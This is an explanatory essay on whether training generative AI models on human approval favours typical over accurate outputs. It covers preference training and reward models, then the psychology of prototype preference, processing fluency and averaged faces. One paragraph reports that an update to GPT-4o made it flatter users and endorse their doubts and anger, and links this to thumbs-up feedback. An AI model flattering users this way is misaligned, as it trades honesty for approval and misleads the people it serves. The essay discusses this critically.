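# Does training on human approval favour the typical over the accurate?

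## The argument and the terms it depends on

Preference training is a stage in making generative AI models, the systems that write text or produce pictures on request. Developers show people two outputs for the same request, record which one they prefer, and adjust the model to make outputs like the preferred one more likely. The technical literature mostly calls this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Researchers first tried it on simulated robots and Atari games, and it became widely known at the end of 2022 with OpenAI's ChatGPT. Makers of image generators do something similar. Midjourney shows its users several pictures for each request, and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that such companies tune their models on what the users pick.

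Separately, psychologists have found that people often like typical, easily processed things more than unusual ones, and that they tend to judge easily processed statements true. If raters favour typical outputs, a model trained on their choices might drift towards stereotyped or averaged outputs, even where those are less accurate. This worry is plausible, but it depends on five claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true, and on the words "typical" and "accurate", which each have several meanings.

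### How approval becomes a training signal

A language model begins as a base model, which developers train only to predict how existing text continues. Lambert gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplied George W. Bush's name, then continued with the governor of Florida, an Arizona senator and a law about internet gambling. A web page might plausibly continue that way, but it is a poor reply to someone who wanted an answer.

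Supervised fine-tuning trains the base model to answer requests. People write good replies to sample requests, or developers take replies from an existing model, and developers then train the base model to predict those replies. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the recipe that later developers treated as standard. Its model, InstructGPT, started from OpenAI's base model GPT-3, and the supervised fine-tuning used about 13,000 requests.

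Comparing two responses is easier than writing a good one, so the next step relies on comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to each of some 33,000 requests. Each ranking yields preference pairs, which are two responses to the same request with a record of which one the rater preferred. A ranking of four responses yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the record contains a good deal of personal taste or noise. It also contains only relative judgments. Lambert points out that the preferred response is often just better than the alternatives rather than correct, and that sometimes every response is wrong.

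From the pairs, developers train a reward model, a second network that scores how much people would approve of an output. They usually fit it with the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two outputs. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, then exp(1 − 2) is about 0.37, and the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 1/1.37, or 73%. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73%, because only the gap matters. Equal scores give 50%. Training adjusts the scores so that the predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

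The formula can also be used in reverse, to calculate the gap in scores from how often raters prefer one answer to another. Suppose that raters choose plain wording over unusual wording 55% of the time when two answers are otherwise equal. The gap is then the natural logarithm of 0.55/0.45, or about 0.20. The reward model therefore gives plain wording a small, steady bonus, and the score doesn't show whether raters preferred that wording because it was useful or out of habit.

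In the last step, the language model writes answers to many requests (about 31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Developers maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence between the tuned model and its starting point. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. Here, it is the average, over many outputs of the tuned model, of the logarithm of each output's probability under the tuned model divided by its probability under the starting model. The KL coefficient β sets how strongly this divergence is penalised.

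In an invented example, the starting model gives the plain answer and the unusual answer half the time each, and training shifts this to 90% and 10%. The KL divergence is about 0.37. With the bonus of 0.20 for plain wording, the shift raises the average reward by 0.08. This gain exceeds the penalty at β = 0.1, where the penalty is 0.037, but not at β = 1, where it is 0.37.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) show in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that, without a KL penalty, the best solution keeps only the outputs with the highest reward, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Variety can therefore disappear without any bias towards the typical, and evidence for the argument about typicality has to rule this explanation out.

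Not all developers follow this recipe. Some skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs, with the same objective. Many replace part of the human ratings with ratings from other models, and Lambert notes that the balance between the two in the latest systems is unknown outside the companies. Any bias in the model-generated ratings comes directly from the rating model and only indirectly from people.

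Developers also mix approval with other signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The company had just withdrawn an update that made its model GPT-4o flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI concluded that several changes had together weakened its main reward signal, and that the clicks had probably made the shift worse, since user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The episode concerns agreeableness rather than typicality, but it shows that a bias in approval can reach a released product within one update.

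### Answers that a program can check

Some tasks can be scored without human approval. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lambert gives the example of summing all prime numbers below 20, where a script extracts the final number from the response and compares it with 77. If the task is to write a function that returns Fibonacci numbers, the program runs the code on known cases, such as the tenth number, which must be 55. The reward depends only on whether the solution passes the check, not on how familiar or fluent it looks.

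This makes checkable tasks a natural comparison for any claim about raters' taste, but the comparison has limits. Most requests, such as one for a poem about a goldfish, cannot be checked this way. A correctness check also does not reward variety, since a model that always gives the same one of ten correct solutions gets full marks. Many developers of reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) even drop the KL penalty at this stage, because a simple check is harder to exploit than a learned score. Released models have also usually had both kinds of training. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for instance, finished training its model R1 with a stage that combined checkable problems and preference-based reward models. An odd habit in a released model therefore cannot be attributed to preference data until someone has compared the model before and after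 each stage.

### The five premises

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, set out the argument for language models in its fullest form, from the psychology of raters to the behaviour of trained models. With a last step about accuracy added, it runs as follows:

1. People prefer typical items, other things equal.
2. Their comparisons of model outputs record this preference.
3. Training on those comparisons enlarges it.
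4. The model's outputs become more typical as a result.
5. Accuracy suffers.

Zhang and colleagues argue for the first four steps. They conclude that these lead to mode collapse, in which a model's outputs concentrate on a few answers when many would be acceptable. They present this as a loss of variety, not a rise in factual error, so the step to accuracy needs separate support.

The opening premise depends on the qualifier "other things equal". For this argument, typicality bias means a tendency to prefer the more typical of two outputs that are equally good at the task. A cook who picks the standard recipe because it works does not show this bias. The recipe may also have become standard because it works. Good answers and typical answers overlap in this way, so a raw count of how often the typical one wins is a poor measure of bias.

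A preference that people show in psychological experiments may not appear in the records that developers use. Raters are paid workers with written instructions. Ouyang and colleagues told them to prioritise helpfulness to the user when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. Lambert lists as an open question whether such workers follow the instructions or their own tastes. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports that raters also prefer more assertive outputs. If they choose an answer that is both assertive and conventionally phrased, either trait may be the reason, and finding out which requires a comparison that holds one of them fixed.

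The claim about enlargement requires the trained model to favour typical outputs more than its raters did. If raters choose the typical output 55% of the time and the model then produces it 55% of the time, the model has copied its raters' faults without enlarging them. For enlargement, the 55% in the data must become 70% or 95% in the outputs. The invented numbers above show that this can happen when β is small, but not that it happens in practice, or that the preference pairs are the cause when it does. Drawing on earlier research, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that the stage at which variety shrinks differs between families of models. In some, the largest drop comes during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference data are used.

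A model can become less varied without becoming more typical. A chatbot that told the same very strange joke every time would have collapsed without becoming typical, while one that told a hundred different stock jokes would have become typical but kept some variety. Studies usually measure variety, so they need a second measurement to show how typical the remaining outputs are. Models also do not always collapse. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* compared models' variety with a target's and found that some were too varied, depending on the model and the data.

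The early evidence on accuracy is mixed. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* found that overall preference scores give too little weight to factual errors, which supports the argument. Yet preference training was part of the process that made InstructGPT more truthful than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3, on tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only the information supplied. InstructGPT also gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to measure truthfulness. These results compare a fully tuned model with a base model, so part of the gain may come from the human-written demonstrations InstructGPT was also trained on. They still count against any simple claim that training on approval makes models less truthful.

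The argument needs every premise to be true, so moderate doubts about each add up. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, granted the ones before it, would give the whole argument about a 33% chance. The conclusion could still be true even if the argument fails. For example, a model may produce stereotyped pictures simply because the pictures it first learned from were stereotyped.

### What "typical" can mean

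Typicality, strictly, is how close an item lies to the centre of its category, that is, to the average of its members on the features that matter. The most typical member is the prototype, and it may be an average that no real member matches. Three other properties often pass under the same name:

- Frequency is how often something occurs.
- Closeness to an ideal is how well an item serves the purpose or the taste that people bring to the category. The ideal umbrella never turns inside out, and the average umbrella does.
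- A social stereotype is a shared belief about what members of a group are like, and the belief may exaggerate a real difference or invent one.

A composite face shows how typicality differs from frequency. Averaging a hundred portraits, aligned at the eyes and mouth, produces a face nearer to the centre of the set than almost any sitter's face. The composite is therefore highly typical, but its frequency is zero because nobody has that face. Averaging also blurs away spots and wrinkles, which brings the face closer to an ideal of smooth skin. If raters like the composite, they may like its centrality, its skin, or how easy it is to take in, which psychologists call processing fluency. Fluency is also distinct from typicality, since large print and repetition make an item easier to process without moving it closer to the centre of a set.

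Suppose a town has 550 students aged about 25 and 450 pensioners aged about 75. The mean age is 47.5, but no resident is close to that age. Someone asks an image model for a picture of a resident. If training has pushed the model towards the average, the picture shows a middle-aged person. A push towards the most frequent case gives a student every time. If outsiders think of the place as a retirement town, a push towards that stereotype gives a pensioner, even though pensioners are the smaller group. A push towards an ideal might give whichever resident looks healthiest. People could call the model "too typical" for any of these pictures, but they would be describing different faults.

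The distinction affects how to read the main evidence. Zhang and colleagues measure typicality by the probability that a base model assigns to a text. This is closest to frequency in writing, which differs from frequency in the world because people write more about plane crashes than about safe landings. In their account, training pushes a model towards whichever of several equally good outputs the base model already made most probable. In the town example, this predicts the student, not the 47-year-old. Evidence for their account is therefore not evidence that models produce averages. In one of their examples, they asked directly for the name of a US state, and the model kept giving a few answers such as California and Texas. Those are the two most populous states and are mentioned often in print, but neither is close to an average state.

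### What "accurate" can mean

An output is factually correct if what it states is true, such as that George W. Bush was president of the United States in 2006. It is faithful to the request if it does what the user wanted. Lambert's sample requests include a goldfish poem in which each sentence starts with the letter g, a condition a poem can meet or miss without stating any fact. A persuasive essay for a false claim can be faithful, and an output that answers a different question is unfaithful even if everything it states is true.

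A third sense of accuracy applies only to sets of outputs. A set is accurate if its members occur in the right proportions, such as those found in the real population. This creates a difficulty for preference pairs in particular, because a rater sees only two outputs and picks one. That choice doesn't show how often each kind of output should appear across a thousand requests, so even a careful, unbiased rater gives little guidance on the right proportions.

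*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when prompts called for an even choice among several options, models returned the same option in more than 94% of calls. Each answer was acceptable on its own, but together they were far from an even split. The paper attributes this to the training that teaches models to follow instructions. That is a broader cause than raters' preference for typical answers, so the result illustrates this sense of accuracy better than it supports the argument.

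An example shows how the senses interact. Suppose that 85% of the workers in some occupation are women, and that an image model draws a woman every time someone requests a picture of one of these workers. Each picture is plausible and does what the user asked, so none is wrong on its own. But a set of 100 pictures is wrong because it shows only women, while a representative set would show about 85 women and 15 men.

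Users will rarely notice that a model over-represents women. A model that exactly matched the workforce, which is 85% women, would still fill a set of four pictures with women 52% of the time (0.85 to the fourth power). A user would need to see about 20 pictures, all of women, before chance became an unlikely explanation, since the matching model would produce such a set only about 4% of the time.

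Suppose 85% of the workers in a job are women. A rater who compares a picture of a woman with one of a man, and picks the woman as the better picture of the job, has not obviously made a mistake. "Woman" is the best guess for the sex of one unknown worker, and always guessing it would be right 85% of the time. Guessing "woman" 85% of the time and "man" 15% of the time would be right only 74.5% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²). But always picking the woman would produce a set of pictures with no men. In this case, whether favouring the typical reduces accuracy depends entirely on whether the user needs the best single guess or a set with the right proportion of women. That proportion is also open to dispute, because it may be 85% in one country and 60% in another, and the designer of a recruitment campaign may want half the pictures to show men.

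The example does not separate frequency from stereotype, because most of the workers are women and people probably picture a woman too. An occupation that is 60% women but that most people imagine as male would separate them. For that occupation, a model that follows frequency too closely would draw only women, and one that follows the stereotype would draw mostly men.

How far preference training is responsible for the missing men also depends on how often the model drew men beforehand. If it drew women 85% of the time before preference training and 100% afterwards, preference training removed all the men. But if it already drew women 97% of the time, because the photographs it first learned from showed few men in that job, then the original data account for twelve of the fifteen missing percentage points and preference training for three.

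## The preference for typical things and the ease of processing them

A long line of research, most of it about looks, supports the claim that people prefer typical items. Psychologists call this tendency the prototype preference effect, or "beauty in averageness". Vogel, Ingendahl and Winkielman (2020), in *The Architecture of Prototype Preferences*, define it as a preference for prototypical over atypical members of a neutral category, and expect it to reverse in categories that people dislike. Researchers mostly agree that the effect exists but disagree about its cause. The cause matters for preference training because a taste that evolved for choosing mates would have little bearing on how raters judge an essay, while a general liking for whatever is easy to take in could affect any kind of output.

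### Averaged faces

In *Composite Portraits, Made by Combining Those of Many Different Persons* (1879), the scientist Francis Galton described a way to photograph an average face. He hung portraits one in front of another on a pair of pins, with the eyes aligned, and exposed a single plate to each in turn. If there were eight portraits and the plate needed eighty seconds of light, each portrait got ten seconds. Features that most sitters shared came out sharp and dark, and individual peculiarities almost vanished.

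Galton was looking for criminal types, so he began by combining portraits of men convicted of murder, manslaughter and violent robbery. What he called their "villainous irregularities" disappeared in the composites, which were better looking than the men themselves. He also printed a letter to Charles Darwin from A. L. Austin, a New Zealander who had merged pairs of portraits in a stereoscope and noticed the same improvement in women's faces.

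Langlois and Roggman (1990), in *Attractive Faces Are Only Average*, tested this observation in an experiment. They predicted, from evolutionary theory and theories of how people process information, that average faces would be attractive. American students did find composite faces more attractive than the individual faces used to make them. *Attractiveness of Composite Faces* (1995) reports that students in New Zealand, China, Nigeria and India also found the composites more attractive, although all the faces were of white New Zealanders.

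However, people may like these composites for reasons other than typicality. Besides smoothing the skin, blending makes a face more symmetrical, because individual asymmetries, such as a nose that leans to one side, average out.

In *Are Average Facial Configurations Attractive Only Because of Their Symmetry?* (1999), Rhodes, Sumich and Byatt made every face image perfectly symmetrical and then varied how average it was. Moving a face towards the average still made it more attractive, so symmetry cannot fully explain why average faces are attractive.

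Researchers can avoid the smoothing that blending causes by measuring unblended photographs. Kleisner, Tureček and colleagues did this in *Distinctiveness and femininity, rather than symmetry and masculinity, affect facial attractiveness* (2024), using 1,550 faces from ten countries: Brazil, Cameroon, Czechia, Colombia, India, Namibia, Romania, Turkey, the UK and Vietnam. They marked 72 points on each face and calculated how far its shape lay from the average for that sex and country. People of the opposite sex from the same culture rated its attractiveness. Faces further from the average received lower ratings in all ten populations. Blending cannot explain this result, though skin could still play some part if people with average features happen to have smoother skin.

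The same study found no effect of symmetry after controlling for distance from the average. Asymmetry and distance from the average had a correlation of almost 0.3, and Kleisner and colleagues point out that it is nearly impossible to make a face lopsided without also making it unusual. In earlier studies that measured symmetry alone, some of the apparent appeal of symmetry may therefore have come from averageness.

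What counts as average seems to depend on the faces a person knows. Apicella and colleagues found that the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania who had seen few Europeans, did not favour average European faces, unlike Europeans. *Self-reported social media use does not affect cross-cultural consensus in first impressions* contrasts the Hadza with people in Vietnam, South Africa and Colombia, who evidently know enough European faces to judge them much as Europeans do. This suggests that people build the prototype from experience, even if their liking for it is inborn.

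### Dogs, watches and cars

One explanation for the appeal of average faces is that they signal a mate's good health or good genes, so people who found them attractive had more surviving children. Rhodes and Halberstadt (2002), in *Facial Attractiveness*, describe a test that used photographs of 316 seventeen-year-old Californians whose medical records physicians had scored for health. Men with more average faces had been healthier as children, and women with more average faces were healthier at the time of the photograph. Symmetry was unrelated to health at any age. Kleisner and colleagues, however, find no repeatedly confirmed link between facial averageness and any marker of genetic quality, and cite one study in which men with more average faces had poorer semen quality.

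In *The Attractiveness of Nonface Averages* (2000), Halberstadt and Rhodes reported that people prefer typical dogs, birds and wristwatches. Even a firm link with health would not explain the preference for typical watches. The study used fifty items of each kind. About a third of the participants rated how typical the items looked, another third rated their attractiveness, and the rest rated their familiarity. The correlation between typicality and attractiveness was 0.69 for dogs, 0.65 for watches and 0.50 for birds, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

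A simpler explanation is that people may like average items because they often look familiar, even to people who have never seen them. When Halberstadt and Rhodes held familiarity constant statistically, the correlation between averageness and attractiveness fell only to 0.58 for dogs and 0.47 for birds, but to 0.13 for watches. They found the same division in *It's not just average faces that are attractive* (2003), where they altered images to make them more or less average. After they controlled for familiarity, averageness and attractiveness remained linked for birds and fish, but not for cars. They suggest that people like familiar things of all kinds, and may also have a separate preference for average features in living creatures.

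If that is right, a rater who favours a standard-looking chair or a stock opening sentence may do so because it is familiar from past experience rather than because it is typical of its category.

Evidence on typicality and liking for things other than faces goes back at least to Martindale and Moore's 1988 work on visual patterns, which *Measuring design typicality* cites among the early studies. In that paper, Mayer and Landwehr also raise a problem with much of this research. People asked which designs are most typical may pick the ones they find beautiful, in which case typicality would predict beauty by definition. Using separate groups of raters, as Halberstadt and Rhodes did, does not fully solve this, because beauty can influence anyone's judgement of what is typical.

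Mayer and Landwehr therefore had computers measure the typicality of 77 car models, from subcompacts to SUVs, and compared the results with ratings from 365 people. One of their four measures, taken from earlier studies by Landwehr and colleagues, calculates how far points such as the corner of a headlight lie from the same points on an averaged car. Three of the four measures predicted how much people liked a car's looks, so the preference does not depend on circular ratings. But the measure based on these points predicted liking and not how easy people found the car to process, which is hard to explain if the preference comes from ease.

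The evidence from sales is weaker. Mayer and Landwehr had 2013 German registration figures for 58 of the models, and people's ratings of typicality predicted sales. Among the computer measures, only a comparison of light and dark areas across the image was related to sales, and only marginally. Landwehr and colleagues had reported in 2013 that typical designs sell better and that ease of processing explains why, though in ratings people preferred typical designs when they had seen them only a few times. Sales figures record real purchases, but they also reflect price, brand and reliability. Cause can also run the other way, because a car that sells well becomes common and so comes to look typical.

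### Why ease might please

Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman, in *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure* (2004), proposed a mechanism that would apply to both faces and watches. Typicality makes things easier to process, as do symmetry, strong contrast and repetition. Easy processing feels mildly good, perhaps because it means that recognition is going well, or that the thing is familiar and so probably harmless. People then take this feeling for a reaction to the object and judge the object more favourably. The effect should be strongest when the ease is unexpected and people don't know its source, and should disappear when they attribute the feeling to something irrelevant.

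The theory is often called hedonic fluency. It is meant to explain mild, immediate pleasure and not artistic merit, which people assess partly by reasoning.

Hedonic fluency differs from mere exposure, the finding that people come to like a neutral thing more after seeing it repeatedly. Repetition may work by making the thing easier to process, so hedonic fluency can explain mere exposure. But it also predicts that people will like things they have never seen, if something else makes them easy to process. A prototype can be new to the viewer and still easy to recognise, because it resembles many things the viewer has seen.

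Several experiments support the link between ease and liking by changing how easy a picture is to process without changing the picture. Reber and colleagues describe one in which participants saw slightly blurred drawings of everyday objects, each preceded by a faint outline that flashed too briefly to notice. When the outline matched the object, people recognised the drawing faster and liked it more. In another experiment, by Winkielman and Fazendeiro, words came before clear pictures. People liked the pictures most after a matching word ("dog" before a dog), less after a related word ("key" before a lock), and least after an unrelated word ("snow" before a desk).

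Winkielman and Fazendeiro then played music during a similar task. They told some participants that it might affect how easily things came to mind, and these people still preferred the pictures that followed related words. They told others that the music might affect their feelings about the pictures, and these participants showed no such preference. This fits the idea that people rely on the pleasant feeling rather than the ease itself, and stop relying on that feeling once they have another explanation for it.

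People may even attach the feeling to the wrong object. Knight, Flavell and Mattys (2025), in *Sounds easy, looks nice*, asked people to press a key when a tone changed pitch, while a shape moved across the screen. The tone was either as loud as the background noise, which made the task easy, or much fainter. The shapes were equally easy to see in both conditions, yet people liked them more when the listening task was easy. The effect persisted when there was a delay between the sound and the shape, but was less reliable when the shape stood still.

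These experiments show that ease can cause liking. They leave open whether ease is the reason that people like typical things.

### The dot-pattern experiments

Winkielman, Halberstadt and colleagues took up that question in *Prototypes Are Attractive Because They Are Easy on the Mind* (2006), using dot patterns, which have no mate value and which nobody had seen before. They made two prototypes by placing eight dots at random on a grid, then made variants by moving the dots. At the lowest of four levels of distortion, each dot had a 75% chance of staying where it was. At the highest level, every dot moved, by an average of about two and a half times its own width.

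Sixty-eight students first learned the two categories, called "Acks" and "Blubs", from 80 examples. They then rated the attractiveness of 120 new patterns on a ten-point scale. Finally, they sorted the same patterns into Acks and Blubs as fast as they could. Winkielman and colleagues measured fluency by sorting time, and averaged the ratings and times for each pattern across students.

A repeat of the experiment used 66 other students and two new prototypes, a square and a diamond made of eight dots. People can name these shapes and may have other reasons for liking them, so their liking might have depended less on how easy the patterns were to process. Half the students sorted the patterns before rating them, to check whether the order of the tasks mattered, and it did not.

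| Correlation between | Random dots | Square and diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Distortion and sorting time | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Distortion and attractiveness | −0.37 | −0.80 |
| Sorting time and attractiveness | −0.48 | −0.78 |
| Distortion and attractiveness, with sorting time held constant | −0.20 | −0.62 |

In both experiments, students sorted patterns faster and found them more attractive when they were closer to the prototype. The correlation is much stronger for squares and diamonds than for random dots, but typicality may not fully explain it. Moving the dots of a square also spoils its symmetry and makes it a worse square, as Winkielman and colleagues acknowledge, so the pattern moves away from an ideal as well as an average. The random dots are a purer test of typicality, and for them the level of distortion accounts for about 14% of the variation in average attractiveness (0.37 squared).

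The last row of the table concerns mediation. If typical patterns please people because they are easy to process, the link between typicality and attractiveness should shrink when sorting time is held constant. It shrank by more than chance would readily explain, but it did not disappear. Sobel's z, the test statistic, was 3.45 for the random dots and 7.78 for the shapes, against a usual threshold of 1.96. Going by the published correlations, sorting time accounts for about half of the link in the first experiment and a little over a third in the second.

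Those shares are unreliable estimates of how much ease contributes, because Winkielman and colleagues set the distortion but only measured the sorting time. The dots moved at random, so two patterns at the same level of distortion could lie at different distances from the prototype, and the nearer one would be quicker to sort. Sorting time is therefore partly a second, finer measure of typicality, and it would seem to explain some of the link even if ease had no effect on liking. Some other property, such as a compact outline, might also make a pattern quicker to sort and nicer to look at.

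Sorting time can also understate the role of fluency, because a key press is a rough measure of mental ease. Winkielman and colleagues suggest that it misses earlier stages of perception. The typicality effect that remained after they controlled for sorting time may therefore reflect fluency that the timing missed, or a liking for typicality itself, and the correlations cannot separate the two.

Their facial-muscle experiment comes closer to testing causation. Twenty-one students looked at fifteen distorted versions of a nine-dot prototype for one second each, without seeing the prototype itself. They then saw that prototype and another whose variants they had not seen. The experimenters varied which categories each student had studied, so the preparation differed while the dots stayed the same. Electrodes recorded activity in the cheek muscle used in smiling and the brow muscle used in frowning.

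Cheek activity was higher for the prepared prototype, and brow activity did not differ. Students also said they liked the prepared prototype more. A distorted pattern they had already seen once did not reliably increase either cheek activity or liking, so a single earlier exposure does not explain the result. The muscle response also makes it less likely that students were merely using the attractiveness scale to report how regular a pattern looked.

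The evidence is still thin. With 21 students, the test statistic F has to exceed 4.35 to pass the usual 5% threshold. The cheek result was just above this, at 4.72, and the liking result was just below it, at 4.13. The experiment also could not separate ease of processing from familiarity, because preparing a prototype increases both.

### How large the preference is

The correlations that suggest a strong preference for typical things, such as 0.69 for dogs, are based on ratings averaged over many people. Averaging removes most of the differences in personal taste. Personal taste matters much more in a preference pair, which usually records one person's choice.

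In *Further evidence that averageness and femininity, rather than symmetry and masculinity, predict facial attractiveness* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2025), 400 people rated unaltered photographs of either 50 men or 50 women on a seven-point scale. The paper's figures suggest that a face one standard deviation further from the average (roughly the usual gap between two faces picked at random) scored about a quarter of a point lower, after allowing for symmetry and femininity. Lee and colleagues call their effects "quite weak".

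Individual ratings in that study had a standard deviation of nearly 1.5 points. If they follow a bell curve, one person would rate the more average of two such faces higher about 55% of the time. The true figure is probably a little higher, because some of the spread comes from some raters being harsher than others, and that difference cancels out when one person judges both faces. Even so, the less average face would get the higher rating more than 40% of the time.

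In *Perceived attractiveness of Czech faces across 10 cultures* (2019), Kočnar, Saribay and Kleisner found a significant preference for average faces in only six of the ten cultures. Raters in Cameroon, Namibia and India showed no significant preference for average female faces. According to *Environmental convergence in facial preferences*, the best-liked faces seem to be near the average but not exactly at it.

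For preference training, the 55% matters more than the 0.69. A preference of that size gives the typical output only a small bonus in reward, which a clear difference in quality would outweigh. It could still decide many close comparisons, if raters reading answers have the same preference as people looking at faces.

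## When people prefer the unusual

Most of the evidence that people prefer typical things comes from quick ratings of inoffensive things, such as birds, watches and dot patterns. People often respond differently when they dislike the whole category, or when they have the time and motive to work out something difficult. Both can happen when people rate AI outputs, because some readers have come to dislike prose that sounds machine-written, and reading two essays takes longer than glancing at two faces.

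### Typical members of disliked categories

Vogel and colleagues reasoned that people expect typical members of a category to have more of the properties they associate with it. For example, people expect a typical fruit to be sweet and a typical hooligan to be aggressive. Typicality should therefore make members of a pleasant category more appealing and members of an unpleasant category less appealing.

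To test this, they reused the "Acks" and "Blubs" from the earlier dot-pattern experiments. Students first saw 28 variants of each category, but not the prototypes. Each variant of one category appeared next to a pleasant photograph, such as a puppy, and each variant of the other next to an unpleasant one, such as dental treatment. The students then rated, from 1 to 9, how much they liked each prototype, a variant they had seen and a new variant. The researchers named the categories in the first experiment, with 96 students, but never mentioned categories in the second, with 80.

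| Experiment and category | Prototype | New variant | Variant already seen | d (prototype against new variant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, pleasant | 6.30 | 6.00 | 6.07 | 0.13 |
| First, unpleasant | 4.01 | 4.20 | 4.13 | −0.08 |
| Second, pleasant | 6.22 | 5.81 | 5.96 | 0.16 |
| Second, unpleasant | 3.35 | 3.68 | 3.60 | −0.13 |

The last column gives the gap in standard deviations (d), and these effects are small. If ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.13 means a student would rate the prototype above a new variant about 54% of the time, and a d of −0.13 means about 46%. The photographs had a much larger effect. In the first experiment, the pleasant prototype scored 2.3 points above the unpleasant one, while typicality changed ratings by at most 0.3 points.

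A third experiment, with 57 participants, added the timed sorting task from the earlier experiments. Participants again sorted typical patterns faster, whichever photographs had accompanied them. Faster sorting was associated with higher liking in the pleasant category and lower liking in the unpleasant one. Typicality raised liking in the pleasant category, but this time its negative effect in the unpleasant category was not statistically reliable.

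None of the three experiments found an overall preference for typical patterns. This weakens the first premise less than it might seem to, because half the categories were unpleasant by design and none was neutral. In each experiment, typicality increased liking in the pleasant category slightly more than it reduced liking in the unpleasant one, which is consistent with a small general liking for the typical. But a strong, automatic liking for whatever is easy to process should still have produced an overall preference.

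Vogel and colleagues offer two ways to reconcile this with the many studies of neutral categories. Everyday experience is generally mildly pleasant, so a new, neutral category may take on a mildly pleasant association. Alternatively, ease may give brief pleasure that knowledge about the category then overrides. They also suggest why Galton's composites of criminals looked better than the men themselves. The blended face may no longer have looked like a criminal's, so viewers did not judge it by their negative associations with criminals.

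### Attractive faces that are not average

Even in a category that people like, the most attractive member may not be the most typical. Perrett, May and Yoshikawa (1994), in *Facial shape and judgements of female attractiveness*, compared the average shape of a whole sample of faces with the average shape of the attractive faces in it. People preferred the second composite, although the first was more typical of the sample. Perrett and colleagues then exaggerated the differences between the two composites. If the attractive faces had slightly narrower jaws than the whole sample, for example, this would make the jaw narrower still. People found the exaggerated faces even more attractive, and the preferences of Japanese and white observers ran in the same direction.

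Rhodes and Tremewan (1996), in *Averageness, Exaggeration, and Facial Attractiveness*, reached an apparently opposite result. They used a computerised caricature generator to move faces towards or away from the average. Attractiveness rose with averageness, and caricatures were not attractive. Composites made from line drawings, which avoid some of the problems of blended photographs, were also more attractive than individual faces.

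The two findings can both be right. A caricature usually exaggerates what is peculiar to one person, such as a large nose or a crooked chin, but Perrett and colleagues exaggerated only what attractive faces had in common. Most departures from the average may make a face less attractive, while a few make it more attractive. Femininity seems to be one of those few. *Effects of sexual dimorphism on facial attractiveness* reports that people in Britain and Japan preferred feminised faces to average ones, whether the faces were female or male.

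*Dissociating averageness and attractiveness* (DeBruine, Jones and colleagues, 2007) tested the same question with visual adaptation. After people look at faces of one kind for a while, similar faces seem both more normal and more attractive to them. If faces were attractive because they were close to average, the two judgements should shift together. Across five experiments, judgements of normality shifted in the usual way, but those of attractiveness followed a very different pattern. DeBruine and colleagues conclude that some specific, non-average features are particularly attractive.

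For faces, then, raters' choices would pull a model towards an ideal that lies near the average but to one side of it.

### Quick pleasure and slower interest

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Berlyne proposed that novelty, conflict and uncertainty make a thing more arousing, and that people like a medium amount of arousal more than a little or a lot, so liking follows an inverted U. *Stimulus Complexity Can Enhance Art Appreciation* (Husselman, Filho and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies with conflicting results. People preferred simple images in some, complex images in others, and moderately complex images in still others. An inverted U can fit all of these results if its peak can move, which makes it hard to refute.

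Designers have a similar rule of thumb, Raymond Loewy's "most advanced, yet acceptable". Hekkert, Snelders and van Wieringen examined it in *'Most Advanced, yet acceptable'* (2003), which treats typicality and novelty as joint predictors of what people like in industrial design. A kettle, for example, can have a new shape and still be easy to recognise as a kettle. *The joint effect of typicality and novelty on aesthetic pleasure* proposes that typicality satisfies a need for safety and novelty satisfies a need to explore, so people like products best when they meet both needs.

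This complicates the "other things equal" condition in the first premise, because new designs are usually less typical. If people like both typicality and novelty, a typical design's lack of novelty counts against it, and a raw comparison shows only the net effect. A weak preference for typical outputs in a set of ratings could therefore hide a stronger one that is partly cancelled by a preference for novelty.

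Graf and Landwehr (2015), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Fluency-Based Aesthetics*, replace the single curve with two stages. A person first takes in an object automatically. If this is easier than expected, the person feels pleasure and often stops there. If it is harder, the person feels displeasure, but the difficulty also signals that more effort might be worthwhile. A person who wants to understand the object then examines it deliberately. If the difficulty lessens, the person finds the object interesting. Otherwise they may be confused, or bored if there was nothing to work out.

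Expectation matters in this account because people notice how easy something is to process mainly by contrast. Graf and Landwehr describe an experiment in which participants saw Japanese characters too briefly to notice them. Those who later rated a mixture of these characters and new ones preferred the ones they had already been shown. Those who rated only characters they had been shown had no such preference, since none stood out as easier to process.

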